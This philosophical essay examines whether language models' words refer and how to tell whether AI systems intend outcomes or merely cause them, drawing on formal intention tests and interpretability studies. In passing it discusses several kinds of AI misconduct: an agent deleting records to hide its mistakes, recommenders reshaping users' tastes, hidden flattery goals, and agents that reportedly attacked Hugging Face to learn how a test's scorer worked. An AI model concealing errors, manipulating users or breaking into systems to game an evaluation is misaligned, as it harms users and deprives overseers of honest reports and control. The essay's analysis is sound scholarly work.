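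Hattiangadi and Schoubye think this holds for words in general. Marks on paper could belong to any number of possible languages, and the speaker's intentions settle which conventions she is following. When Sita says there is something in the boot, she may be speaking Canadian English and mean footwear, or British English and mean the back of a car. The intention can be implicit. For a speaker to mean the animal when she says "bat", it is enough that her concept of the animal, rather than her concept of the sports equipment, explains why she used the word.

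They use what they call ersatz meaning to explain why models are useful. If a model answers a question about flying mammals by mentioning bats, readers assume that "bats" means the animals, because otherwise the answer would be irrelevant. In effect, readers pretend that a competent speaker wrote the answer. They can learn something true this way, just as they could from a sentence that an ant happened to trace in the sand.

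But Hattiangadi and Schoubye accept two cases in which a word gets its meaning from intentions other than its producer's. In one, Sita overhears the sentence about the bat without knowing which kind of bat the speaker meant. When she reports that someone said a bat was stuck in the window, her "bat" means whatever the speaker's did. The other is a photocopy of Rachel Carson's *Silent Spring*. The photocopier has no intentions, but the copy is meaningful because Carson had them and the machine preserved her text. The question for a model is whether training preserves meaning as photocopying does.

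There are reasons to doubt this. Sita knows that she is reporting someone else's words, and Hattiangadi and Schoubye follow Kripke in holding that such deference requires an intention. Another reason is that a model writes sentences nobody has written before. Harvey Lederman and Kyle Mahowald, who compared models to copying devices in 2024, answer that a model copies individual words and arranges them in ways that depend on what is intelligible in its training texts.

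Hattiangadi and Schoubye reply by imagining a community that writes the same texts as we do but means something very different by them. A model trained on that community's texts would end up with the same weights and output as one trained on ours, so it is sensitive only to patterns that usually accompany intelligibility. This is a fair criticism of Lederman and Mahowald's explanation, but it does not refute Koch's. Causal theorists have always held that two speakers could be exactly alike inside and still refer to different men called Peano, if their causal chains led to different men. They would likewise expect the two models' words to refer to different things even though their weights are the same.

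To support the second premise, Hattiangadi and Schoubye describe how models process text. A model receives numbered tokens, which often do not match units of meaning, and "bat" gets the same vector in both senses. The same kind of network can process proteins or brain scans, and nothing in it marks its data as language. The model is trained only on which tokens follow which, and it picks each token partly at random.

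Some of these points prove little. Like tokens, letters are not units of meaning, yet readers recover words from them. The word "bat" gets the same vector in every context only at the start of processing. Later layers combine that vector with information from the surrounding words, so the activations for "bat" differ between a sentence about caves and one about cricket. Hattiangadi and Schoubye also describe an implicit intention as just a connection from an internal representation to behaviour. The "France" direction that Anthropic's researchers swapped for the "China" direction is connected to behaviour in this way, so it could be part of an implicit intention if it represents France. Facts about tokens cannot settle whether it does, which is the question of referential grounding.

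### An old name

The name "Aristotle" shows how much the training texts can help determine what a model's words refer to. Green notes that some of these texts will be about the philosopher and others about the shipping magnate Aristotle Onassis. Suppose that 970 of 1,000 passages are about the philosopher and 30 about Onassis. A user asks whom Jacqueline Kennedy married in 1968. The model names Onassis and adds, "Aristotle was born in Smyrna."

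This sentence is surely about Onassis, and true. If the name referred to its dominant source in the training texts as a whole, the sentence would be about the philosopher, who was born in Stagira, and it would be false. Green would say that the name is ambiguous and that we can tell from the context which man is likely meant. Where the context does not help, he accepts that there may be no fact of the matter, and points out that people sometimes speak ambiguously without realising it.

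A causal theorist can be more specific by asking what produced the name on this occasion. The name followed a question about Jacqueline Kennedy, and the birthplace presumably came from the 30 passages rather than the 970. Researchers could test this by replacing the activations for "Aristotle" with those from a sentence about the Lyceum, the philosopher's school. If the model then gave Stagira as the birthplace, the original activations would have been carrying information from the texts about Onassis. That would be a good reason to say the name referred to Onassis, without ascribing an intention to the model.

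Causal history does not always settle which object a model's words refer to. Suppose the model writes that Aristotle taught Alexander the Great and owned a fleet of oil tankers. Texts about the philosopher and texts about Aristotle Onassis have both contributed to the sentence, so its causal history does not favour either man. If a person had written it, we could ask whom she meant, and she might have a clear answer. For a model without intentions, there may be nothing further to find out. Hattiangadi and Schoubye are right that in such a case intentions can settle the reference when inheritance can't.

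### A new name

Sometimes a model's word has no earlier use from which to inherit a reference. Suppose an archaeologist gives a model the measurements of 60 pottery fragments. It replies that numbers 4, 11, 23, 38 and 52 come from a single pot, which it will call Tovrel, and that Tovrel probably had two handles. She later finds the missing pieces, which show that the pot had only one handle. The model seems to have said something false about this pot.

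No training text used "Tovrel" for the pot, which was still underground when people wrote the texts. If the name never occurred in them, the model had no reference to inherit. If it occurred as the surname of a dentist in Antwerp, inheritance would make the model's sentence about the dentist. The tokens from which the model assembled the name, perhaps "Tov" and "rel", do not refer to anything. More text from before the excavation would not help. Lederman and Mahowald call this the novel reference problem, and it is a problem for the view that models only pass on meanings that people have already given to words.

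The accounts that explain how "Aristotle" refers have different resources for explaining "Tovrel":

| What gives a name its reference | "Aristotle" | "Tovrel" |
|---|---|---|
| A chain through the training texts | Refers to the man at the other end of the chain | There is no chain yet |
| The dominant source of information | Refers to the main source of what the model has stored about him | Could refer to the pot if information in the prompt counts as well as training data |
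| The conventions of English | Is ambiguous between the two men | Refers if the conventions cover new names |
| The designers' purposes | Depends on the public use of the name | There is no public use yet |
| The producer's intentions | Refers only if the model has intentions | Refers only if the model has intentions |

The second row shows that a causal theory can still connect the model's words to the pot. The pot produced the fragments, the fragments produced the measurements, and the measurements are in the prompt. There would be no such chain if the model named a pot that it predicted the archaeologist would find in the next trench, because that pot has not influenced anything in the conversation.

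A description would cover both pots. Koch grants that a model could in principle introduce a name with a description and that users could then pick it up. The words "pot" and "fragment" have inherited their meanings, and the archaeologist's list connects the numbers to actual fragments, so "the pot that these five fragments came from" fits one pot. But somebody or something still has to make "Tovrel" the name of whatever fits the description, and producing a sentence that announces the name is not enough, just as a photocopier does not name a ship by copying the sentence "I name this ship *Endeavour*".

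Lederman and Mahowald take the problem as evidence that models have beliefs, desires and intentions. That conclusion follows most easily from interpretationism, the view that a system has such states if the best explanation of its behaviour is that it is rational and has them. Interpretationism does not require consciousness or a particular internal state for each intention. If the model keeps using "Tovrel" for the same pot and withdraws what it said about the handles when the archaeologist corrects it, the simplest explanation may be that it means that pot. But the argument starts from the claim that the new name refers, and Hattiangadi and Schoubye could reply that the name has only ersatz meaning until the archaeologist starts using it herself.

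Her use would certainly be enough to make "Tovrel" a name from then on, and this may be all that happens in most conversations. But it does not explain cases without a human reader. Suppose two AI agents are repairing a program. One writes that it will call a faulty file "Heron", and the other uses that name to find and fix the file. "Heron" seems to work as a name here, even though no person ever sees the messages.

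On Millikan's theory, a name that the agents keep repeating because it leads them to the same file could acquire the function of coordinating them. But that might take several exchanges, in which case the first use of "Heron" would refer to nothing. A better reply is that English already has a convention for introducing names, in which someone describes a thing and says what she will call it, and the name then stands for that thing. This convention might cover new names, whoever or whatever follows it, just as the rule for reading a honeybee's dance covers new meadows. The model would then have inherited the practice of naming from its training texts, while "Tovrel" would get its reference from the description and the pot. This is the most promising way to explain new names without intentions, but it assumes that a model can follow the convention rather than merely reproduce the sentences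 of people who did.

### Whether the model has the referent in mind

A name can refer to something even when the person or machine producing it isn't thinking of that thing. The man who repeats "Mbwa anabweka" need not be thinking of dogs, and the photocopier does not think at all. Koch claims only that a model's words refer. He leaves open whether the model itself never refers to anything or always refers to whatever its words do. He has some sympathy for the second option but does not argue for it. If the second option were true simply because of how we define a model's reference, we would learn nothing new about the model from it.

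Pepp's argument from consumerist semantics is about the text a model produces. Millière and Buckner also credit her with a suggestion about the model itself, that it might have a primitive ability to have an object in mind. Someone could accept the argument and reject the suggestion. To show that "Eiffel Tower" in a model's output refers to the tower, we can look at the history of the words and at what the model was responding to. Showing that the model had the tower in mind also requires evidence that one of its states is about the tower.

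New names may offer better evidence of this than old ones, because the model cannot rely on other people's use of the name. Suppose the archaeologist tells the model that fragment 52 came from a different pot. If "Tovrel" was only short for "the pot that these five fragments came from", it now refers to nothing. A person who had the pot in mind would keep the name for the pot that the other four fragments came from and correct her estimate of its size. If the model did the same, it would be treating "Tovrel" as the name of a pot it had been partly wrong about.

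The model might have learned to do this from texts in which people correct themselves, so the behaviour alone would not be conclusive. As with the two aquariums, researchers could describe two similar pots to the model and swap the states that their new names produce. If the model then assigned each pot's fragments, size and handles to the other, even in answers that used neither name, it would be keeping track of the pots and not only of their names. That would be evidence about what the model has in mind, which could not be established from what its words refer to.

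## Judging whether a system intended an outcome or only caused it

When a recommender system changes what its users like, it influences something outside itself, whereas the earlier checks began with something outside influencing the system. We can still ask whether the outcome mattered to the system's success. The system intended the outcome if it acted in order to bring it about, either as an end or as a means to something else. An outcome that the system caused without acting for that purpose is a side effect, even if the system foresaw it.

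### Two bombers

The philosopher Michael Bratman illustrated the difference in *Intention, Plans, and Practical Reason* (1987). Terror Bomber plans to bomb a school because the children's deaths will frighten the enemy into surrendering. Strategic Bomber plans to bomb a munitions factory next to a school. He knows the explosion will kill the children, and he has decided with regret that the raid is worth it. Both men expect and cause the same deaths, but only Terror Bomber intends them.

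Bratman explained this by the role an intention plays in a person's thinking. An intention prompts the planning of means, so Terror Bomber has to work out when the school will be full. It also rules out conflicting plans. Suppose each man considers moving troops but realises this would alarm the enemy into evacuating the children. Terror Bomber has to reject the move or give up his raid, while Strategic Bomber can go ahead with both. Finally, an intention guides conduct. If the children moved to another building, Terror Bomber, unlike Strategic Bomber, would change his target to follow them.

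We can apply these marks to an AI agent, a model that carries out a task over many steps using software tools. Suppose someone asks an agent to free some disk space, and it deletes a folder that held the only record of its own earlier mistakes. We would expect an agent that meant to hide the mistakes, but not one that was only trying to free space, to look for other copies of the record, avoid any step that would restore it, and try again to delete it if it survived, even after the disk had plenty of room.

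Intentions are easier to identify in some older AI programs. *Agents and Philosophy* credits Bratman's book with inspiring the belief-desire-intention architecture, which Rao and Georgeff formalised in 1995. In this architecture, intentions are commitments to particular plans. Designers build these commitments into the program, so they can look up its intentions. Nobody builds such commitments into a neural network, so we need a test that does not assume we already know where the intentions are.

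### Guaranteeing the outcome

Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner (2018), in *Towards Formal Definitions of Blameworthiness, Intention, and Moral Responsibility*, start from the idea that someone who acts to bring about an outcome would lose that reason for acting if the outcome were going to happen anyway. They describe the agent's situation with a causal model, a set of variables and equations for how each variable depends on others. The agent assigns probabilities to the ways the world might work and a utility to each way things could turn out. Expected utility (EU) is the average of these utilities, weighted by the probabilities.

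Suppose that the agent did A when it could have done B. Take a set *Y* of variables, and imagine that the agent does B while the variables in *Y* keep the values that A would have given them. The agent intended to affect everything in *Y* if

EU(A) ≤ EU(B, with *Y* as A would have made it),

and no smaller set taken from *Y* would have been enough. Ward, MacDermott and colleagues (2024), in *The Reasons that Agents Act*, adopt the same idea. In their example, Alice waters her plants, but she would not bother if they were certain to grow anyway, so she waters them in order to make them grow.

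Now take a recommender that values only clicks. Option A earns five clicks directly and three more by changing the users' tastes. Option B earns six clicks and changes nothing. The recommender chooses A, by eight clicks to six. If B also changed the users' tastes in the same way, it would earn nine clicks, and the recommender would no longer have a reason to prefer A. The change of taste was therefore a reason for choosing A. Suppose instead that A earns all eight clicks directly and the change of taste earns nothing. Adding the same change to B leaves it with six clicks, so A is still better and the change was a side effect.

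The condition about smaller sets covers agents that have several reasons for acting. Ward and colleagues imagine that Alice gives to charity to help people, to impress her friends and to get a tax deduction, and that no single reason would have been enough. If we guarantee only one of these outcomes, she still has reason to give, so we have to guarantee all three. She also ends up on the charity's mailing list, but guaranteeing that as well makes no difference, so it was a side effect. The last row of the table shows a recommender with two reasons of this kind.

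| What A earns | What B earns | B with A's change of taste | B with A's direct clicks | B with both | The change of taste was |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 directly + 3 through tastes = 8 | 6 | 9 | 5 | 8 | The reason for choosing A |
| 8 directly | 6 | 6 | 8 | 8 | A side effect |
| 7 directly + 3 through tastes = 10 | 6 | 9 | 7 | 10 | One of two reasons |

The test also classifies the bombers correctly. If the children were going to die anyway and the enemy would be just as frightened, Terror Bomber would no longer need to attack, but Strategic Bomber would still have a factory to destroy.

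### Where the test goes wrong

In the first row, the test implies that the recommender did not choose A for its five direct clicks, because B offers more of them. This is odd for a system that values only clicks. Suppose the alternative to A is instead to show the users nothing. Showing nothing would yield three clicks if the change of taste were guaranteed, five if the direct clicks were guaranteed, and A's total of eight only if both were. The recommender then has two reasons for choosing A. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner found the same problem with a philanthropist who picks a programme that supports five schools and four clinics over one that supports two schools and five clinics. Under the test, he intends to help only schools if the alternative is the other programme, but both schools and clinics if the alternative is doing nothing. Because the result depends on the alternatives, they let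 whoever applies the test choose them. They suggest comparing the action with doing nothing, doing what people expect or doing what is morally right, and accept that people may disagree about the choice.

The answer also depends on how finely we divide up the outcomes. In one version of the trolley problem, somebody diverts a runaway trolley onto a loop of track, where it hits a man and stops before it can reach five others. If the model has separate variables for the collision and the man's death, then under this test the person who diverted the trolley intended the collision but not the death. If a single variable covers both, she intended the death. The philosopher Jonathan Bennett raised a similar difficulty about terror bombing, which would work just as well if the victims only seemed to be dead until the war was over. A lawyer for the recommender's owner could likewise argue that the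 system intended people to click as if their tastes had changed, and that the actual change was incidental. This defence is hard to accept, but the test does not exclude it. We need a further reason to treat two outcomes as one when the agent cannot get one without the other.

The condition about smaller sets can also exclude an outcome that the agent intended. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner describe a student who studies to get good grades, which will get her a job. She values the grades at 10, the job at 10 and studying at -1, for a total of 19. If she doesn't study but is guaranteed the job, she gets only 10. If she is guaranteed the grades, the job follows and she gets 20. Guaranteeing the grades alone therefore makes not studying at least as good as studying, and the test implies that she did not intend to get the job. Adding a variable for her sense of accomplishment corrects the result,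 but we would think of adding it only because we already knew what she intended. Ward and colleagues keep the condition about smaller sets, so their definition seems to have the same problem.

So far, the test shows only which variables an agent meant to affect. A surgeon who operates on a dying patient means to affect whether the patient lives, but she does not intend the death if the operation fails. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner therefore add that the intended outcome is the best one the agent considers possible. Ward and colleagues object with the example of a recommender that earns its highest reward when its user falls asleep with the app running. The recommender cannot make anyone fall asleep, yet under Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner's definition it counts as intending the user to watch only if the user is asleep, because that is the best outcome. Ward and colleagues instead apply their definition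 to outcomes in particular circumstances and count only circumstances in which the agent's choice made a difference. The recommender then intends the user to watch when its choice of video keeps the user watching.

### Whose model of the world

Both definitions rely on what the agent believes. The philosopher Roderick Chisholm described a man, called Louis in both papers, who is driving to his uncle's house to kill him. Louis is so nervous that he loses control of the car and runs over a pedestrian, who turns out to be the uncle. Louis wants his uncle dead and causes his death, but he does not intend to kill anyone by running over the pedestrian, whom he believes to be someone else.

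We can't determine what the recommender intended just from what A and B actually earn. Suppose it learned by trial and error that posts like A do well, and has no internal state that tracks its users' tastes. The change in taste still helps explain why training favoured such posts. On a theory that assigns functions by history, changing tastes may even be part of the function of the recommender's behaviour, just as feeding the frog is part of the function of its snapping. But a system that doesn't represent tastes can't have chosen A in order to change them. An outcome can therefore be part of the success conditions of a system's behaviour without the system intending it.

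Researchers often say that the recommender "acts as if" it wanted to change tastes, which is harmless as a description of what the system has an incentive to do. Ward and colleagues distinguish such an incentive, which concerns whether the best policy would benefit from controlling a variable, from an intention, which concerns why the agent chose the policy it did. They prove that both require a causal path from the decision to the outcome and another from the outcome to something the agent values. An agent can therefore have intended the outcome only if its own model contains both paths, but their presence does not show that it did.

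### Watching what changes

Since researchers usually can't read off a neural network's model of the world, Ward and colleagues also propose a test of behaviour. Write Γ(*M*) for what a system does in environment *M*. The system intended to bring about *Y* if

Γ(*M*) ≠ Γ(*M* with *Y* guaranteed),

again with the condition that no smaller set would do. They prove that this agrees with their other definition if the system always does whatever is best for it, even when somebody changes the environment, and departs from its usual behaviour only for a strict gain.

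Researchers applied the test to agents that play CoinRun, a video game in which the player runs through a level to collect a coin. One agent was trained on levels where the coin was always at the far right. When the researchers put a coin directly in front of it, it kept running to the right, so getting the coin had not been its reason for running there. Another agent, trained with coins in various places, stopped heading for the end of the level when it was given a coin. The two agents would have looked the same on the original levels, so the researchers could tell them apart only by changing the environment.

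Ward and colleagues also tried the test on OpenAI's language model GPT-4. A user wrote that he thought he was having a heart attack and asked whether to chew some aspirin, and the model told him to call for emergency help. When he added that an ambulance was on its way, the model answered the question about aspirin instead. Ward and colleagues take this as evidence that the model had intended to make him seek help. In another conversation, they told the model to get the user to say "banana". It gave hints about a long yellow fruit, stopped when the user said "banana", and continued when the user said "apple". When they told it that the user would say "banana" only after saying "monkey", it tried to get the user to say "monkey" first.

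The banana conversations are better evidence than the aspirin conversation. The remark about the ambulance guarantees nothing, because it is only more text for the model to respond to. People would also answer the second message differently from the first, so a system that merely continued conversations as people do would pass the test. The "monkey" instruction makes that explanation less plausible, because few conversations the model could have trained on contain a breakfast suggestion designed to make somebody mention monkeys. The instruction also comes closer to Bratman's marks, because the model had to find a means and then move on once that means had worked.

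A thermostat passes the test too, because it stops heating a room that is already warm. Ward and colleagues accept that their behavioural definition covers a very wide range of systems, and say that it is more appropriate for systems that we can better describe as rational agents. So passing the test shows that a system's behaviour depends on an outcome, but we need other evidence that it has anything like a plan.

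The test can also mislead us about systems that do plan. A user asked GPT-4 to translate a French text containing instructions for making an explosive, and it did. When the user added that he already knew how to make that explosive, the model refused. Its behaviour changed when the user's knowledge was guaranteed, so the test implies that it had been trying to teach him. Ward and colleagues suggest two other explanations. The model may not have recognised what the instructions were for until the user named the explosive. Or it may have known all along, but given more weight to avoiding harm than to being helpful once the explosive was named. They think that in the second case it may have intended to instruct the user. But it could also have meant only to provide a translation, knowing what the user would learn from it. A researcher could check whether naming the explosive caused the refusal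 by naming it without saying that the user knows how to make it. If the model still refused, the user's claim to know would not be needed to explain the refusal.

### Plans inside a language model

The alternative is to look for states inside the model that do what intentions do. In the AITEC Philosophy Podcast episode *Iwan Williams*, about his paper "Intention-like representations in language models?", Williams contrasts believing that there is beer in the fridge with intending to put some there. The belief is supposed to match what is already in the fridge, while the intention is supposed to change what is in it. He notes that researchers are more comfortable ascribing beliefs to models than intentions. He checks states inside models for five properties that philosophers associate with intentions, including directing behaviour, planning and commitment, and finds that current models have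 some of them and lack others. He suspects that there may be no clear yes or no answer to whether a model has intentions, and that it can be more informative to say in which respects a state is like an intention.

The best-known candidates for an intended outcome come from poetry. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025), researchers at Anthropic gave Claude 3.5 Haiku a first line that ended in "grab it", and the model completed the couplet with "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". A feature for "rabbit" was active at the end of the first line, before the model had written any of the second. When the researchers suppressed that feature, the model wrote a different line that ended in "habit". When they put in a feature for "green", the line ended in "green". So the model had not waited until the end of the second line to look for a rhyme.

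In *What's the Plan?*, Maar and colleagues (2026) found such planning even in models with one billion parameters, or adjustable weights, which is small by current standards. Adding a vector at the end of one line changed the rhyme at the end of the next line and the words leading up to it. The same method changed the answer to a question, such as "whale", and the words before it.

The state for "rabbit" fits Bratman's marks of intention well on guiding conduct, since the words of the line lead up to the rhyme. It fits fairly well on planning means, because the model has to find words that make "rabbit" a sensible ending. The evidence that it rules out conflicting plans is weaker, because "habit" and "rabbit" were active together, which looks more like a shortlist than a decision.

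A state for "rabbit" might also be a forecast of how the line will end rather than a plan for it, since a language model learns to predict text. Elizabeth Anscombe, in *Intention* (1957), compared a man shopping from a list with a detective who follows him and writes down what he buys. The two lists may be identical. But if both say "butter" and the man comes home with margarine, the detective's list is wrong, whereas the shopper's mistake is in what he bought.

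To apply this to a model, a researcher could insert an unexpected word halfway through the second line, chosen so that "rabbit" was still possible but no longer the easiest ending. If the state were only a forecast, it should change to whatever ending had become most likely. If the model instead chose its next words to get back to "rabbit", the state would be working more like the shopper's list. The comparison is imperfect because people also drop their plans when circumstances change. But if the model never chose words that led back to the planned one, it would be hard to call the state a commitment.

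Friedman and Duede describe a method for classifying a model's states. It lists the typical functions of beliefs, desires and intentions, and assigns a state to one of these categories if it has exactly one of the three sets of functions. Apart from their doubts about the tools, the state for "rabbit" suggests another problem. When a system predicts text that it is also writing, a single state could function both as a belief about the next line and as an intention to write it. The method could not classify such a state, but Williams's approach would at least let us report both resemblances.

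### Stable aims

Most claims about what an AI system intended concern something larger than a rhyme planned for one line, such as deceiving a user. Judging these claims means asking whether the system's behaviour over a whole task makes sense as the pursuit of a goal. The 2026 version of *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* considers this question under interpretationism, the view that a system's desires are the goals its actions promote. Goldstein and Levinstein first answer the objection that producing text is hardly acting by pointing out that a person whose whole life took place in text could still have beliefs and desires. They also cite experiments in which models played bargaining games and changed their strategies after playing the other role. For example, ChatGPT based on GPT-3 made more generous offers if it had already played the role of receiving them.

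Agents that write software provide stronger evidence. They break a task into parts, write an explicit plan, run tests and try something else when a test fails. Goldstein and Levinstein still hesitate, because users set the agents' goals, the agents begin each session without memories of earlier ones, and their behaviour results from several kinds of training and instruction that may conflict.

The first of these reasons seems weak, because an employee who does what her manager asks still intends to finish the job. Lack of memory matters for ambitions that last for years, but Bratman's marks of intention can all be present within an afternoon's work. Conflict between sources of behaviour is more serious, as the request for a translation shows. If a single word can switch the model from helpfulness in one reply to caution in the next, there may be no fact about what it was trying to achieve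 over the whole conversation.

Goldstein and Levinstein think instability may be the most serious threat to the view that models have beliefs and desires. A small change in a prompt's wording can lead to very different behaviour. One reply is that each session produces a separate agent with its own goals, so the instance playing chess wants to win and has no interest in poetry. Another is that all instances share a hidden goal, such as pleasing the user, and sometimes say things they don't believe to achieve it.

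A claim that a system has a hidden goal needs independent support, because a hidden goal can be proposed to fit almost any pattern of behaviour. Guaranteeing the outcome and checking whether the behaviour changes could provide some. If a model flatters users because it wants their approval, it should flatter them less when their approval is already certain. Goldstein and Levinstein call for more research on how well models' strategies survive changes to the prompt, and leave open whether models are disposed to act as beliefs and desires require. They expect this question to be easier to settle for those who think mental states are internal representations with particular roles, because researchers can examine a model's internal states directly.

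### Sampling and choosing

In *Why Sampling Is Not Choosing*, Keshet (2026) argues that no amount of such evidence would make a language model a responsible agent. He holds that a morally responsible agent must be able to make commitments, which requires having states that mean something to it and being able to regard actions as its own. A person who intends to keep a promise can later recognise that she has broken it. A model produces each token by a random draw, so the same prompt can lead to different answers, but Keshet does not count this variation as choice. He extends the argument to models that write out their reasoning, because they select among candidate answers by likelihood, consistency or an external score, without recognising one reason as better than another.

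Randomness in how a model's tokens are sampled is not itself choice, but it is compatible with choice. A tourist who tosses a coin to decide between two roads to the sea still intends to reach the sea. Developers can also switch the randomness off, so that the model always produces the most likely token, and this would hardly give it intentions if it had none before. Researchers could use the randomness to test for intention by running the same task a hundred times. If the model reaches the same result by different routes, adjusting whenever a randomly chosen word takes it off course, that result is a better candidate for something it intended than anything that happened on only one run.

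Keshet also says that training involves no sampling and that its objective covers only regularities in language. This is true of pre-training but not of training on automatically checked answers, which can make a model's behavior depend on the results of its earlier word choices. This dependence does not show that the model makes commitments, but an argument based on how models are trained has to account for it.

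His argument therefore depends mainly on the claim that a model's states mean nothing to the model. That claim is part of the earlier dispute about whether functional theories can explain aboutness, which the facts about sampling do not help to settle. His conclusion also concerns moral responsibility, which requires more than intent. A cat stalking a bird adjusts its approach, waits and tries again, and we can say that it intends to catch the bird without holding the cat morally responsible. Someone could accept that models are not responsible for anything they do and still ask which of their effects were side effects.

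### What people mean by "intentionally"

All these tests treat foreseen side effects as unintended, but ordinary speakers do not always do so. In a 2003 study, the philosopher Joshua Knobe told people about a company chairman who approves a new programme that will make money and harm the environment. The chairman says he doesn't care about the environment and only wants the profit. Of those asked, 82% said he harmed the environment intentionally. When the programme would help the environment instead, and the chairman was just as indifferent, only 23% said he helped it intentionally. On the formal test, both effects were side effects, because he would have approved the programme for the profit alone.

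In *A Simple Definition of "Intentionally"* (2021), Tadeg Quillien and Tamsin German propose that people regard an outcome as intentional to the extent that it was caused by how much the agent wanted it to happen or not to happen. Most people would want to avoid harming the environment, and a chairman who felt that way might have stopped the harmful programme, so the harm seems to result from his unusual lack of concern. The helpful programme would have gone ahead even if he had cared, so his attitude made no difference to the help. In their studies, people's judgements about intention closely followed their judgements about causation.

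Quillien and German's account is about whether the outcome depended on the agent's attitude to it, whereas the formal test is about whether the agent's choice depended on getting the outcome. Suppose a company's managers know that their recommender is making users angrier, and keep it running because it is profitable. They may not be aiming at the anger, but people could reasonably say that they caused it intentionally, since managers who cared would have switched the system off. The recommender itself is a less clear case. If it has no attitude to anger, we have to decide whether its lack of concern is a cause in the same way as the chairman's, or whether only people who could be expected to care can be indifferent.

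The law also recognizes indirect intent. In an example that Ward and colleagues take from the researcher Hal Ashton, someone puts a bomb on a plane to collect the insurance on it. He does not want to kill the passengers, but their deaths are almost certain. Ward and colleagues' definition covers only direct intent, so finding that an AI system did not intend a harm by that definition would not settle whether a court should hold that a person who caused the same harm in the same way intended it.

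Ordinary judgements help us find out what people mean by "intentionally", but they are poor evidence about what happens inside a machine. In *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models*, Freire, Nahon and colleagues (2026) recall a classic experiment in which people watched an animation of triangles and circles and described it as a story of pursuit, conflict and escape. People also ascribed understanding to ELIZA, a simple 1960s chatbot. Herman Cappelen and Josh Dever think that such impressions soon disappear with ELIZA but survive long conversations with language models. Freire and colleagues answer that even perfectly consistent conversation would not show that the impressions were correct, and might only strengthen the illusion.

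The same caution applies to reports of what an agent was trying to do. In August 2026, METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, reported that OpenAI's agents seemed to have attacked the company Hugging Face during a test mainly to learn how the test's scorer worked, rather than to steal the answers. If that is right, agents that already had a full description of the scorer should have had much less reason to attack, while agents that had only the answers might still have attacked. With either motive, breaking in was a means, so the agents intended it if they intended anything. The disruption to Hugging Face could still have been a side effect, unless some part of their plan depended on it.
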